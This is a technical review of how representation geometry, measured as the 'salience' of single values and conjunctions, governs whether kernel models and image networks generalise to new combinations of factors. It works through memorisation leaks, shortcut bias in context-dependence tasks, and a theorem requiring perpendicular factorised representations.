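Suppose two inputs have a similarity of 0 if they share neither colour nor shape, 0.4 if they share one and 1 if they share both. A shared colour and a shared shape each add 0.4, and sharing both adds a further 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. These three contributions add up to 1, so they don't need rescaling. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's notation, S(1;2) = 0.4 and S(2;2) = 0.2, where the first number in brackets is the size of the conjunction and the second is the number of factors. S(1;2) counts twice in the total, once for colour and once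 for shape.

| Representation | Similarity with 0, 1 and 2 shared values | S(1;2) | S(2;2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hot | 0, 1, 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Multi-hot after one wide random ReLU layer | 0.32, 0.61, 1 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| The example above | 0, 0.4, 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Mixed, with *b* = 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Whole-combination | 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

With two factors, S(2;2) is always 1 − 2 × S(1;2), so a single number describes the geometry. Salience leaves out the overall size of the vectors and the similarity of inputs that share nothing. Lippl and Stachenfeld argue that these often have little effect on what a model learns, and both cancel out of the formulas below.

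With more factors, raw similarities can be ambiguous. For example, inputs that share two of three values may become more alike because the representation encodes either single values or pairs of values more strongly. Salience distinguishes these explanations by subtracting the similarity that single values contribute.

### The smallest case

Suppose the first factor is either A or B, and the second is either c or d. A model trains on (A, c), whose correct answer is 1, and (B, c), whose correct answer is −1. It is then tested on (A, d). Only the first factor affects the correct answer, so the model should output 1.

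The two training examples share the value c, so their similarity is 0.4. The coefficients of the kernel model must satisfy

a₁ + 0.4a₂ = 1
0.4a₁ + a₂ = −1

The solution is a₁ = 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and a₂ = −1.67. The test input (A, d) has a similarity of 0.4 with (A, c) and 0 with (B, c), so its output is 0.4 × 1.67 = 0.67. Writing S for S(1;2), the general result is

output = S / (1 − S)

This is 1 for the multi-hot code, where S = 0.5, and 0 for the whole-combination code, where S = 0. Since d is a new value here, this is not strictly a test on a new combination of familiar values. But d adds nothing to the output, and the entire shortfall comes from the missing pair.

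The cause is the preference for small weights. The model can reach an output of 1 on (A, c) by putting weight on A, on the pair, or on both. (It puts none on c, because the two examples pull that weight in opposite directions.) A feature with low salience needs a large weight to have much effect. If A contributes *u* and the pair contributes the rest, the sum of squared weights for this example is

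u²/0.4 + (1 − u)²/0.2

Cheng and Lippl use a cost of the same form to explain how kernel models learn rankings. Here it favours a compromise:

| Source of the output for (A, c) | Squared weights | Output for (A, d) |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 2.50 | 1 |
| Two-thirds from A, one-third from the pair | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| The pair alone | 5.00 | 0 |

Because the penalty grows with the square of each contribution, a small contribution from the pair adds almost nothing to it and reduces the penalty for the weight on A. A kernel model trained this way will therefore make some use of the pair whenever the representation encodes it at all.

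An output of 0.67 still has the right sign, so a model that only has to choose between two classes would be correct. The reduction matters more when inputs are noisy because, as Cheng and Lippl point out, small changes in the input are more likely to flip an answer close to the boundary between the classes. Lippl and Stachenfeld note that the leak also affects a common test of disentangled codes, in which a readout has to identify a single factor.

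Penalising large weights, a common way to discourage memorisation, doesn't help here. In the two-example case, a penalty shrinks the outputs for (A, c) and (A, d) in the same proportion, so the new answer remains two-thirds of the trained one. In Cheng and Lippl's ranking with an exception, a penalty can do harm. When they retrained the readout of language models with increasingly strong penalties, the models eventually became systematically wrong about whether team 3 beats team 7, but still correctly ranked teams on the same side of the exception.

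Cheng and Lippl find that stronger pair encoding also makes exceptions easier to store, although it makes general rules harder to extend. German words often resemble their English translations, for example, but "Gift" means poison, so a learner who has noticed the pattern has to memorise this word separately. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can even help a model handle new combinations. This is compatible with the leak, because a model can reuse what it has memorised about a rare value, whereas a weight on a full combination is useful only for that combination.

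### Geometry and training data in one formula

Lippl and Stachenfeld extended the calculation to symbolic addition, in which the model must add the hidden numbers of two items. Training includes every pair in which at least one item belongs to a chosen set of *p* values, so it covers *p* whole rows and *p* whole columns of the grid. If the chosen values average zero, and so do all the values together, the model's answer to a new pair is

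f(v₁, v₂) = m × (v₁ + v₂), with m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

The answers are therefore proportional to the correct totals. If the averages are not zero, the model may also add a constant.

Most of the proof fits in a few lines. Take an item with the number *v* that is not in the chosen set. As the first item, it occurs in *p* training pairs, once with each chosen value. Let *b* be the sum of the coefficients of those *p* examples. The item's own term is then S × b, and it appears in all *p* outputs. Each output also has a pair term, and together the pair terms come to (1 − 2S) × b. The terms for the second items cancel because the chosen values average zero, and for the same reason the right answers add up to *pv*. This gives

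p × Sb + (1 − 2S) × b = pv

Solving for the item's own term, Sb, gives *m* × *v*. A new pair has no pair term, so its output is the sum of its two items' terms.

This derivation also explains why training on more partners helps. All *p* examples strengthen the same weight on the item, while each pair weight gets support from only one example. With the nine values from −4 to 4, the formula gives these fractions of the correct total:

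| *p* | Training pairs, out of 81 | S = 0.2 | S = 0.4 | S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 1 |

With *p* = 1 and S = 0.4, the model answers 5.33 for the pair 4 and 4 instead of 8. The first row matches the S / (1 − S) from the smallest case, because in both cases the model learned about A from a single partner. When S = 0.5, the pair has no salience and the answers are exact for any *p*. For any lower S, training on more combinations reduces the leak but doesn't remove it. Even if training covered 77 of the 81 pairs (*p* = 7), the answers at S = 0.4 would be about 7% too small.

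A built-in separation of the factors raises S, and a more varied training set raises *p*. Repeating the same training pairs does not change *m*, because it adds no new equations for the model to satisfy. This matches Uselis and colleagues' finding that more images of the same combinations made little difference, although their networks also learned their representations.

The formula contains *p* but not the chosen numbers, so training on all pairs that include −4 or 4 should produce the same *m* as training on all pairs that include −2 or 2. Many people would expect the second case to be harder because the model has to extrapolate to larger numbers.

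### How depth and the nonlinearity change salience

The very wide random ReLU layer in the earlier example mixed colour and shape slightly. Such a layer changes the similarity of two inputs from *u* to

k(u) = (√(1 − u²) + (π − arccos u) × u) / π

with similarities scaled so that identical inputs always have a similarity of 1. Applying the function repeatedly shows what happens in a deeper network. The last two columns give *m* for a readout trained on the final layer.

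| Random layers | Similarity with 0, 1 and 2 shared values | S(1;2) | S(2;2) | *m*, *p* = 1 | *m*, *p* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.32, 0.61, 1 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.60, 0.74, 1 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.74, 0.81, 1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.72 |

Each layer makes all the inputs more alike. The function rises more steeply at high similarities than at low ones, so the gap between no shared values and one shared value shrinks faster than the gap between one shared value and an exact match. After ten layers, the similarity is about 0.87 for no shared values, 0.90 for one shared value and 1 for an exact match, so a red circle is barely more similar to a red square than a blue triangle is.

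Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the salience of the full conjunction approaches 1 as a random ReLU network becomes infinitely deep. In that limit, a readout from the network works like a lookup table, which can store any training set but transfers nothing to new combinations.

With three factors, the salience of pairs first rises with depth, then falls as the full conjunction becomes dominant. Gaussian and squared ReLU nonlinearities make partial conjunctions particularly salient. With two factors, if one is more salient in the input, it increasingly dominates in deeper layers.

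Greater depth does not always produce a lookup table, however. *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2020) examines the kernels of very wide networks in the lazy regime. For ordinary feedforward networks, the scaled similarity of any two different inputs approaches 1/4 as depth increases, however alike they are. Sharing one value then adds nothing to the similarity, so S(1;2) is 0. If the training answers average zero, a model with this kernel fits the training data and outputs 0 for every new input. With 200 training images, kernels for networks of 1,000 or more layers made no training errors but did no better than guessing at telling handwritten 0s from 8s, or aeroplanes from ships.

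Residual networks, which pass each layer's input forward and add a correction to it, avoided this collapse. Huang and colleagues proved that if the corrections become small enough as layers are added, an infinitely deep residual network has the same kernel as a residual network with one layer. For the multi-hot code, their formula gives an S(1;2) of about 0.37, which still implies a leak, but one that does not keep growing with depth. They acknowledge that practical residual networks often improve with depth, which this kernel cannot explain.

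### Evidence from trained networks

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, found a related effect in networks that do change their internal representation. They analysed deep linear networks, which have hidden layers but no nonlinear functions, trained from small random weights. Each input contained shared features, such as size and colour, and at least one unit that was active only for that example. The outputs also had shared and example-specific parts. The shared input features were enough to produce the shared outputs, yet gradient descent always made a fully connected network rely partly on the example-specific input units.

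Separate pathways solved the problem only when they divided the two types of input and output perfectly. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise red. If many of the red things in its training images carry a Ferrari logo, the module may learn to detect the logo instead.

The researchers then trained convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits forming a number from 0 to 999. The networks had to label each digit and the whole number. A single network learned to label the digits in the training images but did worse on test images. When the researchers gave the digit labels their own convolutional layers, the error on those labels fell to nearly zero on both training and test images. This built-in structure helped a great deal, but the researchers had to know in advance which labels to separate.

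Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the addition formula more directly, using pairs of images. Each image category stood for a hidden number, and they shuffled the assignment for each of ten runs, so a handwritten 7 might stand for −2. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits, and residual networks and Vision Transformers (image networks built from attention layers) on CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles. Training updated every layer of each network.

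A conjunction-wise sum described the average answers to new combinations well in all three types of network. The answers were too small and roughly proportional to the correct totals, as the formula predicts. The proportionality was noisier for the residual networks and transformers. These networks also did not fit their training data perfectly, which may have affected their answers.

To vary salience, the researchers changed the distance between the two digits. When the digits lay on top of each other, the small filters of a convolutional network processed both at once, and S(1;2) in an intermediate layer was lower. Moving the digits apart raised S(1;2) and brought the answers to new pairs closer to the correct totals. Accuracy on familiar combinations did not change systematically with distance, so the improvement was not simply due to an easier task. The effect also appeared in residual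 networks and, much more weakly, in Vision Transformers. Adding fully connected layers to the convolutional networks made their errors on new pairs larger, which fits the prediction about depth.

Increasing *p* also reduced the compression. Having to extrapolate mostly made no systematic difference to the convolutional networks. The exception was *p* = 4, where networks trained on pairs that included −2, −1, 1 or 2 gave more compressed answers than those trained on pairs that included −4, −3, 3 or 4.

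Simpler ReLU networks that learned features departed further from the formula. After training on all pairs that included −4 or 4, they gave exact answers for new pairs. After training on all pairs that included −2 or 2, they were exact for numbers inside that range but not outside it, so extrapolation was harder than interpolation for these networks.

The theory doesn't predict exact values for the convolutional networks either. Lippl and Stachenfeld calculated S(1;2) from the kernel that would describe each network if it stayed in the lazy regime. This salience changed substantially during training, so the networks had left that regime. Networks with a higher initial S(1;2) generally gave answers that were less compressed, but the size of the effect did not match the formula.

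Salience was even less informative for the 1,800 models that Locatello and colleagues had trained to disentangle dSprites images. The two factors in this test were horizontal and vertical position, each divided into four categories. Lippl and Stachenfeld estimated S(1;2) for each model's code by averaging the similarities between pairs of inputs that shared the same number of values. The formula predicts smaller errors on new additions for codes with a higher S(1;2), but there was no such trend.

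Irregular similarities alone would not necessarily cause this failure. In the researchers' simulations with random vectors, the formula correctly predicted the average compression, although individual models varied widely. The similarities in the dSprites codes are probably more systematic, since nearby positions tend to have similar codes. Replacing the similarities of all pairs with one average hides that pattern, so a single salience number can miss the part of the geometry that determines a learned code's errors.

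## How gaps in the training data make a wrong rule attractive

A memorisation leak weakens a correct answer, usually without changing its sign, but gaps in the training data can reverse the sign. If the missing combinations are the ones that would contradict a simple wrong rule, that rule fits the remaining data well, and a model that learns it gets the missing combinations wrong. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *shortcut bias*. In their main example, a model with the same representation can get every new combination right or every one wrong, depending on how many combinations they withheld from training.

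### Counting the cases

The example is context dependence, in which the first feature determines the answer in context 1 and the second determines it in context 2. A kernel model can in principle solve this task. Three of each feature's six values belong to category 1 and three to category −1, which makes 36 pairs of feature values:

| First feature's category | Second feature's category | Pairs | Right answer in context 1 | Right answer in context 2 |
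|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 9 | −1 | 1 |

Lippl and Stachenfeld withheld pairs only from the last row, and always in both contexts. They call the three versions of the task CD-1, CD-2 and CD-3, after the number of values of each feature used to form the withheld pairs, so CD-1 leaves out one pair, CD-2 four and CD-3 all nine.

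When no pairs are withheld, half the answers in each context are 1 and half are −1, so the context alone doesn't help predict the answer. Removing pairs from the last row leaves mostly 1s in context 1 and mostly −1s in context 2, so a model can do better than chance in training by using only the context.

| Version | Training cases per context | Cases the context predicts | Accuracy of the context rule in training | Accuracy on withheld cases |
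|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 36 | 18 | 50% | – |
| CD-1 | 35 | 18 | 51% | 0% |
| CD-2 | 32 | 18 | 56% | 0% |
| CD-3 | 27 | 18 | 67% | 0% |

The context rule is wrong on every withheld case, because the right answers in the last row are −1 in context 1 and 1 in context 2. A model that has learned nothing useful would score about 50% on these cases. Accuracy well below 50% therefore suggests that the model has learned a specific wrong rule.

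In all three versions, every withheld case shares two of its three values with some training case. Counting shared values therefore does not distinguish the versions, and they would be equally hard by Camposampiero and colleagues' measure of similarity.

### Why the wrong rule can need smaller weights

Lippl and Stachenfeld trained kernel models with a wide range of geometries on all three versions. Each model got either all or none of the withheld cases right. On CD-3, a model succeeded only if the salience of pairs, S(2;3), was high relative to that of single values, S(1;3). On CD-1 and CD-2, models failed only when S(2;3) was very low.

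The models that failed had much larger weights on the context and on the conjunction of all three values. Lippl and Stachenfeld conclude that these models used the context to predict two-thirds of the training answers and memorised the exceptions.

The preference for small weights helps to explain this. As in the earlier examples, the cost of a contribution is its square divided by its salience. Memorising all 54 training cases of CD-3 costs 54/S(3;3). Now suppose the context contributes 1/3 towards its usual answer. The 36 cases that follow the context rule then need only 2/3 from memory, while the 18 exceptions need 4/3. The cost of memorisation falls to

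(36 × 4/9 + 18 × 16/9) / S(3;3) = 48/S(3;3)

and the context weights add only a little. In CD-2, the best use of the context reduces the cost of memorisation from 64/S(3;3) to 63/S(3;3), and in CD-1 it saves almost nothing. Once a model memorises at all, a larger gap in the data gives it more reason to use the context as well.

The right rule requires no memorisation. It puts a weight of 1 or −1 on each of 12 pairs, each made of a context and a value of the feature that matters in that context, so its penalty is 12/S(2;3). This is lower than the penalty for using the context and memorising the exceptions, unless the full conjunction is about four times as salient as a pair.

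But CD-3 also allows a wrong rule that needs no memorisation. This "majority rule" counts context 1 as 1 and context 2 as −1, adds the categories of the two features, and takes the sign of the total as the answer. It is right on all 54 training cases. On the withheld cases, the two features cancel out, so the context decides the answer, which is always wrong. The rule needs a weight of 1 or −1 on each of the 14 single values, giving a weight penalty of 14/S(1;3). This is smaller than the right rule's penalty whenever a pair is less than 6/7 as salient as a single value. The smallest-weights solution can mix these rules, but its threshold is similar. If the full conjunction has no salience, pairs need to be about 0.81 times as salient as single values for the model to succeed.

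In CD-1 and CD-2, no set of weights on single values fits the training data. Some pairs from the last row remain in the data, and their answer rises from −1 to 1 when the context changes from 1 to 2. For pairs in the row above, the answer falls from 1 to −1. One weight per context cannot produce both changes, so the majority rule also needs memorised exceptions and loses much of its advantage.

### How depth and the nonlinearity reverse the result

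The salience of pairs depends on the network that produces the representation. The table below shows the results of the smallest-weights rule on CD-3, first with a multi-hot code and then with very wide random layers on top of it. The last column gives the output for a withheld case in context 1, where the right answer is −1. Outputs in context 2 have the same size and the opposite sign, so a model gets either all 18 withheld cases right or all of them wrong.

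| Representation | S(1;3) | S(2;3) | S(3;3) | Output (should be negative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hot | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One ReLU layer | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Three ReLU layers | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| One squared ReLU layer | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Three squared ReLU layers | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.19 |

With three layers, replacing ReLU with squared ReLU raises accuracy on new combinations from 0% to 100%. Going from one squared ReLU layer to three has the same effect. The multi-hot code gives the most strongly wrong answer, even though it keeps the factors completely separate and was the best code for picking out red things and for addition.

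The training objective matters too. These outputs are for a classifier, which only has to reach *at least* 1 in the right direction on each training case. The majority rule meets this requirement easily, and its total is 3 when the context and both features agree. If training instead requires an output of *exactly* 1 or −1, the model has to correct that 3 with other weights. All four representations with random layers then give the right answer on the withheld cases. For three ReLU layers, the output changes from 0.22 to −0.52.

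Lippl and Stachenfeld found that the effect of salience persists when the representation is somewhat irregular. In their simulations with random vectors, models scored below chance on CD-3 when single values had the strongest vectors and above chance when pairs did. On CD-2, models scored above chance with both kinds of representation.

### A shortcut in three examples

A shortcut can also weaken an answer without reversing it. Take the earlier two-example case, in which only the first factor matters, and add a third training example:

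(A, c) = 1
(B, c) = −1
(A, d) = 1

The test is (B, d), where the right answer is −1. All four values now occur in training, but B and d never occur together. A shortcut that uses only the second factor, answering −1 for c and 1 for d, is right on two of the three training examples but wrong on the test.

Let two inputs have a similarity of 0 if they share nothing, S if they share one value and 1 if they are identical. The coefficients must satisfy

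a₁ + Sa₂ + Sa₃ = 1
Sa₁ + a₂ = −1
Sa₁ + a₃ = 1

Adding the last two equations gives a₂ + a₃ = −2Sa₁. Substituting this into the first gives a₁ = 1/(1 − 2S²). The test input shares B with the second example and d with the third, so its output is

S(a₂ + a₃) = −2S² / (1 − 2S²)

The size of this output in the right direction is called the *margin*, so the margin here is 2S²/(1 − 2S²). It is 1 for the multi-hot code, where S = 0.5, but only 0.47 at S = 0.4. Splitting up the outputs at S = 0.4 shows where the rest goes:

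| Input | First factor | Second factor | Pair | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, c) | 0.753 | −0.047 | 0.294 | 1 |
| (B, c) | −0.635 | −0.047 | −0.318 | −1 |
| (A, d) | 0.753 | 0.165 | 0.082 | 1 |
| (B, d), new | −0.635 | 0.165 | 0 | −0.47 |

The new combination loses the pair term, as in any memorisation leak. The model has also learned to associate d with the answer 1, which pushes the output towards the wrong answer. The margin was 0.67 in the two-example case at the same S, so the extra training example weakened the test answer.

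With the multi-hot code, the model avoids the shortcut completely in this example but follows it completely in CD-3. Whether representing factors separately protects a model from a shortcut therefore depends on the task and on what is missing from the training data.

### Related results on misleading cues

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found a similar mechanism in tasks such as telling waterbirds from land birds in photographs, where most waterbirds appear in front of water. Its theory assumes that the background is a reliable cue and that the bird itself gives a noisier signal. A model that uses the background has to memorise only the exceptions, while a model that uses the bird has to memorise some fraction of the whole training set. If exceptions are rare enough, the background rule needs smaller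 weights.

In one experiment, networks judged whether people in photographs had blonde hair, a trait correlated with gender in the training data. The smallest network had a test error of 25.6% on the group it handled worst. The largest networks fitted their training data perfectly, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%. Discarding images until all groups were the same size reduced the error to 15.1%, even though only 3.4% of the data remained.

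The same remedy, rebalancing the training data, wouldn't work for CD-3. Making the context uninformative again would mean discarding the nine pairs whose categories are 1 and −1. In the pairs that remained, both features would always have the same category, so no training case would show which feature matters in which context.

Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that a misleading cue is harmful in combination with memorisation. In their example, cows usually stand on grass and camels usually stand on sand. Their linear model first learns to use the background. The exceptions then force it to learn the animal, unless the inputs contain details unique to each example, in which case it memorises the exceptions and continues to rely on the background. CD-3 is harder in one respect, because its training set contains no exceptions to the majority rule.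 Even a readout from the multi-hot code, which cannot memorise combinations, therefore learns the wrong rule.

The preference for small weights may not be the only cause of shortcuts. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) analysed linear networks trained on data in which most examples share a misleading cue. The networks learned this cue faster than the others. After training, it also had more influence on the output, provided that the examples within each group varied enough. This remained true when the training objective discouraged large margins, so changing the objective helps in the CD-3 calculation but does not work in general.

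The effect of the nonlinearity also varies between settings. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) proves that ReLU networks are biased towards easily available cues and that linear networks are not. In CD-3, however, a nonlinearity can remove the shortcut by making pairs more salient.

### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld also tested context dependence in the types of image network they had used for symbolic addition. The image categories now stood for the context and the two features. The convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers all scored above chance on CD-1 and CD-2 and below chance on CD-3, as the kernel theory predicts.

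In the convolutional networks, the researchers again varied the distance between the digits. A conjunction-wise sum described the outputs well at every distance, and the context always had a large weight. When the digits were closer together, that weight shrank, and accuracy on CD-3 rose from below chance to about 50%. Accuracy on CD-1 and CD-2 fell at the same time, so this was not a useful improvement. Overlapping digits make the representation more conjunctive, so the networks probably relied less on the shortcut because they transferred less overall to new combinations.

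The researchers ran a further test on Locatello and colleagues' 1,800 dSprites models. The context was the shape, and the features were its horizontal and vertical position, with four values each. Withholding a quarter of the 16 position pairs left 12 per context. The context predicted 8 of those 12, the same two-thirds as in CD-3. Most models scored below chance on this version but above chance when only one pair was missing.

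This agrees with the theory, but accuracy was low overall, perhaps because the codes barely represented shape. The models must still have used shape to some extent, because a readout that ignored it would give the same answer in both contexts and score exactly 50% on the withheld pairs.

### What this means for conflicting studies

Suppose two research groups test whether representing factors separately helps on CD-3. Both start from the multi-hot code and add three random layers, but one group uses ReLU and the other uses squared ReLU. The group using ReLU would report complete failure, while the group using squared ReLU would report complete success. If both switched to CD-1, they would probably agree. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest that this sensitivity to small experimental choices could explain why researchers disagree about the value of disentangled representations.

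Montero and colleagues (2021) knew of only two earlier studies of whether learned disentanglement helps with new combinations, and these had reached opposite conclusions. Bowers and colleagues (2016) found that a network for recalling lists of words succeeded only when it had learned units that each responded to a single letter. Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) found that both entangled and disentangled codes worked in a language task, as long as the training data were rich enough.

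In Montero and colleagues' experiments, whether the models generalised depended on which combinations were left out of training. The models coped when a single combination was missing, but not when a whole range of pairings was. The degree of disentanglement made no difference to generalisation in either case.

Camposampiero and colleagues explain why some splits can hide a benefit of separate factors. If a network merges shape and size into one feature, it can still handle a new combination whose pairing of shape and size occurred in training. It fails only when that pairing is new. Earlier studies differed in how many values the test and training images shared, and Camposampiero and colleagues argue that readers should consider this when interpreting those studies.

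Other evidence fits the proposed explanation less well. As Yang and colleagues point out, Montero and colleagues chose their splits by hand while Xu and colleagues used random ones, yet neither group found that disentanglement helped.

A misleading correlation could still have caused the failures in Mahon and colleagues' tests, even though their linear readouts did poorly. CD-3 shows that a linear readout can itself learn a shortcut, even when the factors it reads are perfectly separate.

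This explanation is still a conjecture. Lippl and Stachenfeld demonstrated the sensitivity in kernel models on context dependence, and the choice of split affected their image networks as predicted. They did not reanalyse the studies that disagree, most of which tested models on naming a single factor or redrawing an image. A direct test would swap the splits and architectures of two conflicting studies and check whether their conclusions also swap.

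## Whether factors must be encoded along perpendicular directions

Uselis and colleagues (2026) ask what representation a single task requires, even if the best one varies from task to task. Their task is naming each factor's value in an image. They assume a readout that already generalises and work out what the representation must look like, whereas the kernel theory starts from a given representation and works out how a readout will generalise. They conclude that the vector for a combination must be the sum of one vector per value (linear factorisation), and that the directions for different factors must be perpendicular. This conclusion depends heavily on how they define success and on how the readout learns.

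### Three requirements

The encoder stays fixed, and gradient descent trains a linear readout for each factor on some of the combinations. A rule specifies which training sets are allowed. Uselis and colleagues then require three things:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some region of the representation space gets the right value for every factor.
- **Transferability:** after training on any allowed set, the readouts name every value correctly on the whole grid.
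- **Stability:** readouts trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, and divisibility alone limits how few dimensions a representation can have. Three factors with two values each have eight combinations, and each factor's readout divides the space with one flat boundary. In a plane, three lines create at most seven regions, so two dimensions cannot separate all eight combinations. In general, a representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors. One dimension per factor can be enough even for many values, because a readout can give value *j* the score 2*jz* − *j*², where *z* is the position along a line. This score equals *z*² − (*z* − *j*)², so it is highest for the value nearest *z*.

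Stability is the most demanding requirement. If one readout gives a picture a 90% probability of showing a cat, every other readout must also give it 90%. Uselis and colleagues call this an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice.

Their theorem covers factors with two values each, so *k* factors have 2 to the power *k* combinations. It applies to either of two rules for choosing training sets. The first allows any set that contains half the combinations plus one. The second allows an anchor combination and the *k* combinations that each differ from it in one factor. With ten factors, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations, respectively. With two factors, both rules allow any three of the four combinations.

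Under either rule, the three requirements hold exactly when the representation is linearly factorised and the factors' directions are perpendicular. With two factors, the four vectors must be the corners of a rectangle, and with three factors, the eight vectors must be the corners of a box. The sides can have different lengths, and the box can be tilted relative to the axes of the model's individual units, so the condition is weaker than disentanglement.

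### Why the vectors must form a rectangle

The proof relies on a known result about gradient descent. If a linear readout can separate two classes, training with the usual classification loss moves the boundary towards the *maximum-margin* position, which is as far as possible from the nearest training points. This is the smallest-weights rule for a classifier. The maximum-margin boundary cuts the shortest line between the two classes in half at a right angle, if each class is taken to include any point between two of its members. By convention, the readout's output is 1 at one end of the line and −1 at the other.

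With two factors, we can label the four vectors P₀₀, P₁₀, P₀₁ and P₁₁, where the first digit is the value of the first factor.

If training uses P₀₀, P₁₀ and P₀₁, only P₁₀ has the value 1 for the first factor, so it must lie at one end of the shortest line and its output is exactly 1. Each of the four points is alone in its class for one of the allowed training sets, and stability requires the same readout for every set. The first factor's readout must therefore give exactly 1 on P₁₀ and P₁₁ and exactly −1 on P₀₀ and P₀₁. The same reasoning applies to the second factor.

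Now let *v* be the shortest line, written as a vector. After training on P₀₀, P₁₀ and P₀₁, it runs from somewhere between P₀₀ and P₀₁ to P₁₀. After training on P₀₀, P₁₀ and P₁₁, it runs from P₀₀ to somewhere between P₁₀ and P₁₁. Stability makes it the same vector in both cases, so

P₁₀ − v = P₀₀ + s(P₀₁ − P₀₀)
P₀₀ + v = P₁₀ + t(P₁₁ − P₁₀)

where *s* and *t* lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two equations gives

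0 = s(P₀₁ − P₀₀) + t(P₁₁ − P₁₀)

Both differences in brackets change the second factor from 0 to 1, which raises that factor's output by 2. So 2s + 2t = 0, which means *s* and *t* are both zero and *v* is P₁₀ − P₀₀. The same argument with the other two training sets shows that *v* is also P₁₁ − P₀₁. Changing the first factor therefore adds the same vector whatever the second factor is, which is linear factorisation.

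The right angle follows from the first step. The first factor's readout gives the same output on P₀₀ and P₀₁, so the side between them is perpendicular to *v*.

The proof of the converse uses Pythagoras's theorem. In a box, the shortest line between a factor's two classes is an edge, and any two combinations that differ only in that factor are joined by such an edge. If the training set contains such a pair, the readout is the same as if it had trained on the whole grid. Sets built around an anchor contain a pair for every factor by design. Sets with half of the combinations plus one also do, because each factor divides the grid into pairs, and a set with more members than there are pairs must include both members of at least one pair.

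### The right sum at the wrong angle

A small example shows what can go wrong when the vectors add up correctly but the angle is wrong:

00 = (0, 0)
10 = (1, 0)
01 = (−0.8, 0.6)
11 = (0.2, 0.6)

The last vector is the sum of the two before it, so the representation is perfectly additive. Suppose we train the first factor's readout on the first three points. The point 10 is alone in its class, and the nearest point of the other class is 00, so the boundary is the vertical line x = 0.5. But the new combination 11 has x = 0.2, so the readout predicts 0 instead of 1. The second factor's readout makes the same mistake, so the model classifies 11 as 00.

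If 01 is instead at (0, 1), the two directions are perpendicular and 11 is at (1, 1). The boundary is still x = 0.5, and 11 is now on the correct side.

The first representation does allow a correct readout. The line 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.3 runs parallel to the second factor's direction and classifies all four points correctly. However, it passes within 0.3 of the training points, whereas the line x = 0.5 stays at least 0.5 away from them, so gradient descent prefers the wrong line. The result also depends on which point is missing from training:

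| Held-out point | Boundary for the first factor | Held-out point classified |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | x = 0.5 | Wrongly |
| 00 | x = −0.3 | Wrongly |
| 01 | 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.3 | Correctly |
| 10 | 0.6x + 0.8y = 0.3 | Correctly |

The four points form a slanted parallelogram, with angles of 143 degrees at 00 and 11 and 37 degrees at the other two points. Training fails when the three training points are a corner wider than 90 degrees and its two neighbours. Every parallelogram except a rectangle has such a corner, so requiring success on *every* allowed training set rules out all but rectangles.

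A slight slant doesn't necessarily cause errors, though. With sides of equal length, the held-out point is misclassified only if the wide corner exceeds 120 degrees. At 100 degrees the answer is still correct, but the output is 0.65 instead of 1. The limit is tighter if one factor affects the representation much more than the other. If changing the second factor moves the vector six times as far as changing the first, the first factor's readout already fails at 95 degrees.

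Exact right angles therefore follow from stability. Correct answers alone do not require them, or exact sums. In the earlier example of a shortcut with three training examples, a partly mixed code still classified the fourth combination correctly, but with a smaller margin. Uselis and colleagues also construct representations in which a linear readout classifies every value correctly even though sums of value vectors fit the representations poorly, with an R² as low as 0.32. Without stability, points can move within their regions or lie almost on a boundary while accuracy remains 100%.

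The training objective matters here, as it did for context dependence. Suppose training requires outputs of exactly 1 and −1, and the readout can add a constant. On an additive representation, every such readout satisfies

f(11) = f(10) + f(01) − f(00)

If a linear readout fits the three training points exactly, its output for the first factor on 11 is 1 + (−1) − (−1) = 1, which is correct at any angle. Yang and colleagues' readout predicted numbers, which may explain why their control with linearly mixed factor values worked even though random mixing generally destroys right angles.

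### Why an earlier theorem does not need right angles

Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that two combinations per value are enough for a factorised representation. Their theorem makes no assumption about angles. With *n* colours and *n* shapes, it assumes that the 2*n* value vectors span 2*n* − 1 dimensions. In the proof, they take this to mean that no mixture of differences between shapes can equal a difference between colours. The directions in the slanted example are independent in this sense, although they are far from perpendicular.

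The theorem can do without right angles because it builds its classifier by solving equations instead of by gradient descent. The procedure averages the vectors of all the images in each training cell and subtracts the overall average. Each result must equal a colour vector plus a shape vector, and solving these equations gives the individual vectors. On the grid of three colours and three shapes with six training cells, for example, the missing red square is

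red square = red triangle − blue triangle + blue square

A new image is then classifiable by projecting its vector onto the colour directions and the shape directions.

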